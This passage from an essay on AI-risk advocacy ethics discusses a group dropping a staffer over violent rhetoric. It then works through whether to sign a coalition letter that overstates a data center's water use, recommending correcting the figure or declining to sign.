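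Groups have cut ties with allies for reasons other than false claims. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. The center lost someone with decades of experience in television and video, and no one has measured how much trust it preserved.

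### A letter with a false number

Suppose a local coalition asks an AI risk group to sign a letter against a proposed data center. The letter says the center "will use 1.46 billion gallons of water a year". The group finds that the coalition multiplied the daily maximum the permit would allow, 4 million gallons, by 365. Similar data centers use about a fifth of their maximum on average, so a better estimate is about 290 million gallons a year.

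If the group signs, it puts its name to a claim it knows is false. It also gains very little. Over two hundred environmental groups have already called for a national moratorium, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, so one more name would hardly be noticed. Even if the letter succeeded, it would stop a single data center, and Narayanan estimates that a statewide ban would cause a delay of only hours.

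If the group signs the letter and publishes a separate statement that gives its own reason and corrects the number, a reporter may still see only the letter, and anyone who reads both will learn that the group knew the number was wrong and signed anyway. A separate statement works better when the letter is accurate and the signers just care about different things, as in the agreements Sunstein describes.

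The group should therefore first ask the coalition to change the wording and offer a replacement, such as "could draw up to 4 million gallons on the hottest days". That wording is true and keeps the coalition's best point, about peak demand. Asking takes only a few emails, though a coalition with many members may need time to approve the change. If the coalition agrees, the group can sign and say publicly that its own concern is the danger from advanced AI.

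If the coalition refuses to change the number, the group should not sign the letter. It can still write its own letter or speak at the public hearing, and it should tell the coalition why it didn't sign. The group will lose some goodwill and perhaps a place in later negotiations. It needn't attack the letter publicly right away, but if the coalition keeps using the number at events where the group also speaks, the group should correct it there.

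The group also has to decide whether it wants to stop this data center. If companies would mainly use it to run existing models, blocking it would do little to reduce extinction risk, and the group might reasonably decline even an accurate letter. The group would have a much better reason to oppose the data center if it were one of the few sites for training the most advanced models. The company would then also have more at stake, so it would probably check the letter's arithmetic.
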